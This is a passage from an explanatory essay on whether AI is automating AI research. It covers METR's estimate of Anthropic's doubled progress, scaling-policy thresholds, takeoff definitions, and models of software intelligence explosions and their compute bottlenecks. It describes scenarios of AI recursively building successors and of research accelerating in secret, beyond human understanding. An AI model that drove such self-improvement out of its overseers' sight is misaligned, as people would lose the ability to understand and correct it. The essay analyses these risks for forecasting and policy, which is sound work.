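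When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a single jump with Mythos could explain the public models' results alone, but not the results once unreleased internal models are included.

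After considering all the evidence, most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) left out the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

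METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were more important in late 2025. Readers can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster.

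Even if the doubling is accurate, it compares Anthropic with its own past, so it is little evidence of how the company would do without its people. But METR reported that AI could not yet independently make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". That would put Anthropic near the top of the table above, far from the 25% line.

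The doubling is also compatible with much larger claims about individual researchers, as Cotra (2026) shows in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of the algorithms. If the growth of compute has not sped up, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, and Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In a simple economic model where these matter equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes 4 times the labour and tripling it takes 9 times. Cotra settles on roughly 10 times the labour, because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

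In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model sped up their work. The result was about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's figure, but METR treated it as very loose evidence. Cotra's figure depends on the equal weighting. If labour counted for 70% instead of 50%, doubling algorithmic progress would take only about 2.7 times the labour.

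None of this measures whether AI can come up with important ideas, as it would have to if the human researchers left. A direct test would be to ask a model to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had not seen.

A model could fail such a test even at a company where AI had doubled the pace of research, since people can supply the ideas while AI tests them. How much the failure would count against full automation depends on how much progress comes from new ideas. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and that researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. If so, AIs that rarely invented anything might still continue a laboratory's progress for a long time.

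Better measurements may be hard to get. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR found that models increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's own benchmarks.

### Forecasts with their definitions attached

Clark gives a 60% or higher chance that AI will meet his own no-human test by the end of 2028. An author at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives just under 30% for full automation by the same date. One person could hold both views, but would need to think it likely that AI will build a successor alone in 2028, and that it will take another year or two to do so at close to the speed of a fully staffed company.

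Cotra's own guesses for when AI research will be automated could differ by several years depending on the definition. In April she expected adequacy in the next couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more year. She says that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

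Forecasts also change with new evidence. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down, and they named METR's assessment as the biggest single reason. The difference between building a successor at any speed and building it at nearly full speed is large enough to explain much of the gap between Clark and the Redwood author, though nobody can say exactly how much comes from definitions and how much from real disagreement.

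### Why the wording now has consequences

AI companies have written cut-offs of this kind into their safety policies. The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in July 2026 has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, to meet the threshold Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the work. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating AI R&D rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

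The invented laboratory could cross this threshold in its first row, where its AIs can do nothing alone. A warning at that point is reasonable. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it objected that the report's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it.

In August 2026 Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than 2 times. According to Brinsa, the version that Anthropic let METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also said that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic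 risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

In November Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has. Her case may rest on too slow a baseline. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI mattered much, but METR compared recent progress with a period that may have been slow for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio. Whether the threshold has been met also depends on how much of the speed-up AI must have caused. Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as showing that AI alone accelerated progress 1.7-fold. That is less than 2, so on their reading the threshold is met only if the whole doubling counts once AI is plausibly its main cause.

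OpenAI has used a different standard, set out in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the "High" level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, measured against the researchers' 2024 baseline. The "Critical" level requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A company progressing at twice its old speed could meet Anthropic's threshold and still be far from OpenAI's "Critical" level.

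In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a law would have to define "helps". If writing code counts, the wait would apply to every much stronger model that Anthropic wanted its engineers to use, but it might not yet apply to any model if the law covered only those that could build a successor without people. Lorica (2026) raises the same difficulty in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, asking what would count as AI-driven self-improvement under rules for frontier laboratories.

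## Why do forecasters treat this milestone as pivotal, and are they right?

Companies and lawmakers care about what counts as automated AI R&D because many forecasters expect AI to improve much faster once it can do its own research. The forecasters have good reasons to expect a burst of progress, but whether it would become an explosion depends on quantities nobody has measured well, above all how much AI research can speed up without more chips.

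### How AI research became the milestone

Arguments about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, used to be mainly about how long it would last. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* called a takeoff slow if it lasted decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. But AI Impacts, a research group, points out that it was generally unclear what had to happen to count as a takeoff.

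In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined the speed of AI takeoff by its effect on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Even a slow takeoff would mean growth of about 19% a year over those four years, compared with about 3% now. Christiano thought slow takeoff more likely, arguing that somebody would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that this version would already transform the world.

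World output is a poor warning sign, though, because an AI could become dangerous inside a company while growth outside was still ordinary. Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy instead measured takeoff by what AI could do, from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could do all of them. Assuming the second kind arrives by 2100, he gave a 50% chance that the gap would be under three years. He expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, partly because AI companies would adopt it faster. In his simulations, automation made takeoff about 2.5 times shorter.

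Davidson's model also included growing budgets and better chips. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, put more weight on the loop itself. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) lists it with AI 2027 among the influential essays that forecast superintelligence through recursive self-improvement. Aschenbrenner forecast superintelligence by the end of the decade.

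AI 2027 split the route into the chain of milestones described earlier, from superhuman coder to superintelligence, with each system speeding up work on the next. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said in AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. He thought specific hypotheses were valuable even if each one was unlikely. Such hypotheses also let the authors check their scenario against events. In mid-2026, AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

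The authors were never confident that AI would surpass people in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median dates for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI at least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task. When they published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, their medians had moved to December 2030 and January 2035, respectively. Some newspapers exaggerated the change by comparing the year the authors had originally considered most likely with their new medians.

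In April 2026, however, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both medians about a year and a half earlier. It also moved Kokotajlo's date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. One reason was that the length of coding task AI could complete seemed to be doubling roughly every four months, rather than every five and a half as the group had previously estimated. The group's November update moved the dates earlier again.

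One of their methods can be worked out by hand. Kokotajlo estimated in mid-2026 that AI made coding twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it, and that this gain was doubling every five months. He put the Automated Coder at a 20-fold speed-up, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Raising the requirement to 32-fold adds four months, but cutting the doubling time to three and a half months brings the date forward by six. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the trend, which the forecasters inferred partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff.

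### The feedback argument

AI research happens almost entirely on computers, so an AI can do it without a body or a physical laboratory. Once developers have trained an AI that can do the work, they can run as many copies as their chips allow. The copies look for software improvements that make each AI more capable or let the same chips run more copies. The more capable or more numerous AIs then look for further improvements.

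Copying AI systems matters most at the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that the world's research effort was growing by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour was growing more than 500 times as fast as humanity's. If that continued, AI would soon go from a small part of the research workforce to nearly all of it.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, guessed that the extra labour might cut the time in which software efficiency doubles from about six months to one or two months. They acknowledge that the first systems could need so much computing to match an expert's thinking that 10 million of them might do only as much work as a few thousand people.

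A larger workforce raises the speed of research once. For progress to keep accelerating, the gains have to outweigh diminishing returns, since the easy improvements are found first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one paper a month. Its first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them, and if the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, however, the two AIs finish in a month and a half, three-quarters of the time the first doubling took. If each later doubling also took three-quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months.

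Eth and Davidson express the balance as *r*, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of software needs 1/*r* doublings of cumulative effort, so each software doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before. But software that is twice as good provides twice as much AI labour on the same chips, so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last.

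| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First three doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24 and 48 months |
| 1 | The same | 12, 12 and 12 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5 and 6 months |

When *r* is above 1, progress accelerates at fixed compute. If *r* stayed at 2, the doublings would all finish within 41 months, but *r* must fall as software approaches the best that the chips could run.

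The same formula reproduces Eth and Davidson's examples. At an *r* of 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and at an *r* of 3 it takes 63% as long. If the first doubling takes a month, as they suppose, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year even at an *r* of 0.7. They consider that roughly comparable to a year's progress in leading AI systems at the time they wrote, including the gains from growing hardware. So automating AI research could produce a year of rapid progress without an explosion.

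### What researchers know about *r*

Forecasters can estimate *r* in advance from human research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Across algorithms in general, the median improvement was about 28% a year on large problems, while the number of US programmers grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an *r* of around 4. Eth and Davidson tell readers to take this figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

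They also cite more careful estimates by the research group Epoch. The central estimate for computer vision, the closest of these to modern AI, is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle.

These figures mostly measure efficiency, so Eth and Davidson raise them to allow for improvements in what AI can do and for gains that multiply one another, which brings their best guess for *r* to about 1 to 4. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2, because researchers made all this progress while their supply of chips was growing, and it wouldn't be growing in an explosion driven by software alone. They estimate a 30% to 60% chance of a software intelligence explosion if hardware stayed constant once ASARA existed and people didn't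 intervene. The adjustments are rough judgements, and each is large enough to move *r* across the threshold between a fizzle and an explosion.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that, starting from current conditions, AI progress would keep accelerating without growth in human labour or compute if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised AI R&D productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9% gains would multiply productivity by about 2.4, compared with about 4 for 15% gains. They add that the gain per point has been rising lately, so it might reach the required level soon.

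Their condition does not require full automation, which counts against treating full automation as the moment when everything changes.

### Experiments need chips

Adding a thousand researchers achieves little if they are all waiting for the same chips. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett raised this objection in 2025, arguing that AI labour can't replace the compute that experiments use.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how far labour can replace compute in AI research. They used figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to see how the balance between research compute and staff changed as their relative prices changed. From this they estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for scarce compute, but if it is below 1, compute eventually holds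 research back however many AIs are working. In that second case, an explosion would require each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed team of humans could set one off, which Whitfill and Wu find "fairly implausible".

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58 in a model that counted all research compute, so labour looked like a good substitute. In a second model, where experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, the estimate was −0.10, statistically no different from zero. In that case, extra labour would be almost useless without more experiments.

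The data can't show which is right. There are 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. They took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changed, so they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

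Eth and Davidson answer this objection by arguing that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If researchers could train a model the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, each could run experiments of that size. They could also learn more from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AIs with time to spare might catch bugs before experiments start and stop experiments once the answer is clear.

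The first reply works only if small experiments remain useful. A more efficient algorithm lets laboratories train test models with less compute, but companies use the same efficiency to build bigger flagship models. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the two effects cancel, and a laboratory can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. The disagreement therefore depends on whether improvements found on small models still work on large ones.

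Anson Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments will be needed to settle the question. One informative experiment would be to give similar teams of researchers different amounts of compute and compare the improvements they find. Another would be to take improvements that worked on small models and test them at full size. AI companies could also help without running new experiments. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide R&D spending between staff and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

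Training takes time as well as chips, and the largest runs last months. Eth and Davidson think this would delay an explosion more than prevent it, because companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten runs. If the first run took two months and each later one took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. But gains used to shorten runs can't also make the AI more capable, so *r* has to stay above 1 without them. When AI Futures Project added retraining to its own model, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

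### The tasks that are left

The economist Charles Jones argued in 2026 that when work requires many tasks, the slowest ones limit how fast it can go. The same limit applies to a laboratory where AI speeds up only the coding. Even if AI did 95% of a research project instantly, the project would go no more than 20 times faster if people did the remaining 5% at their old speed.

Eth and Davidson point out that the researchers could all move to the remaining 5%, which would then get about 20 times as much human effort as before. The extra effort helps with work that many people can share, but much less with a decision that one person has to make before anything else can start.

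Running more AIs doesn't solve the problem either. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a mixture of tasks that AI can do and tasks that only humans can do, where doing more of one kind doesn't easily make up for a lack of the other. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AIs on the same chips, but even with ten times as many, the company could still be waiting for people, because only greater capability reduces the share of tasks that need them.

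Jones's objection is strongest against the idea that partial automation will quickly lead to an explosion. It is weaker once a company has ASARA, since by definition no remote research job then needs a human. How long the last few tasks will take to automate remains uncertain.

### Research or everything else?

Erdil and Barnett also argue that most of AI's economic value will come from automating work across the economy, not from R&D. Spending on research is small by comparison. Davidson estimated in 2023 that around $20 billion a year was spent on AI software R&D, while AI able to do a fifth of the world's cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to output.

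But forecasters single out AI research because they expect automating it to bring forward the AI that could do all the other jobs, not because of the salaries it would save. Erdil and Barnett's view of where the value lies is therefore compatible with Davidson's view of what comes first.

The forecasters' case depends on skill at AI research carrying over to other work, which may not happen. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as getting better scores on AI R&D benchmarks, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs, and the narrow ones could improve quickly without the broad ones. Even MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI to produce a century's worth of technological progress in under a decade, think fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics.

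### Where the experts split

In July 2025 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a closed workshop on these questions, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Toner and colleagues report broad agreement that an intelligence explosion was possible and that governments and companies should prepare for one now. The participants worried that people would understand less of the research as AI did more of it, and would have less time to react to the results. Research could also accelerate in secret inside a company until its systems suddenly had large effects outside.

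They disagreed widely on how likely this was. Those with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability or a plateau while AI still fell short of people in some important areas. Some of the slower scenarios rest on the objections above, that compounding fades or that a few hard-to-automate tasks hold up the rest. In another, which Toner and colleagues call the "expanding pie", research speeds up a great deal but keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

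Toner and colleagues doubted that new evidence would settle the argument in advance, because each camp could explain away results that seemed to favour the other. At the time, AI models were poor at operating a mouse and keyboard. People who expected a plateau took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected rapid progress blamed the software tools and thought better ones would soon fix it. Likewise, a rising share of automated tasks looks to one camp like the start of runaway progress, but the other can reply that AI is taking the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and that automation will stop when those run out.

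METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled has the same weakness, since it applies to well-specified tasks. It is evidence against the view that AI would make no real difference to the pace of research, but a plateau could still come later. Toner and colleagues suggest watching what human researchers do as AI takes over their old tasks. If researchers keep having to take on new work that AI can't do, that would favour the expanding pie view.
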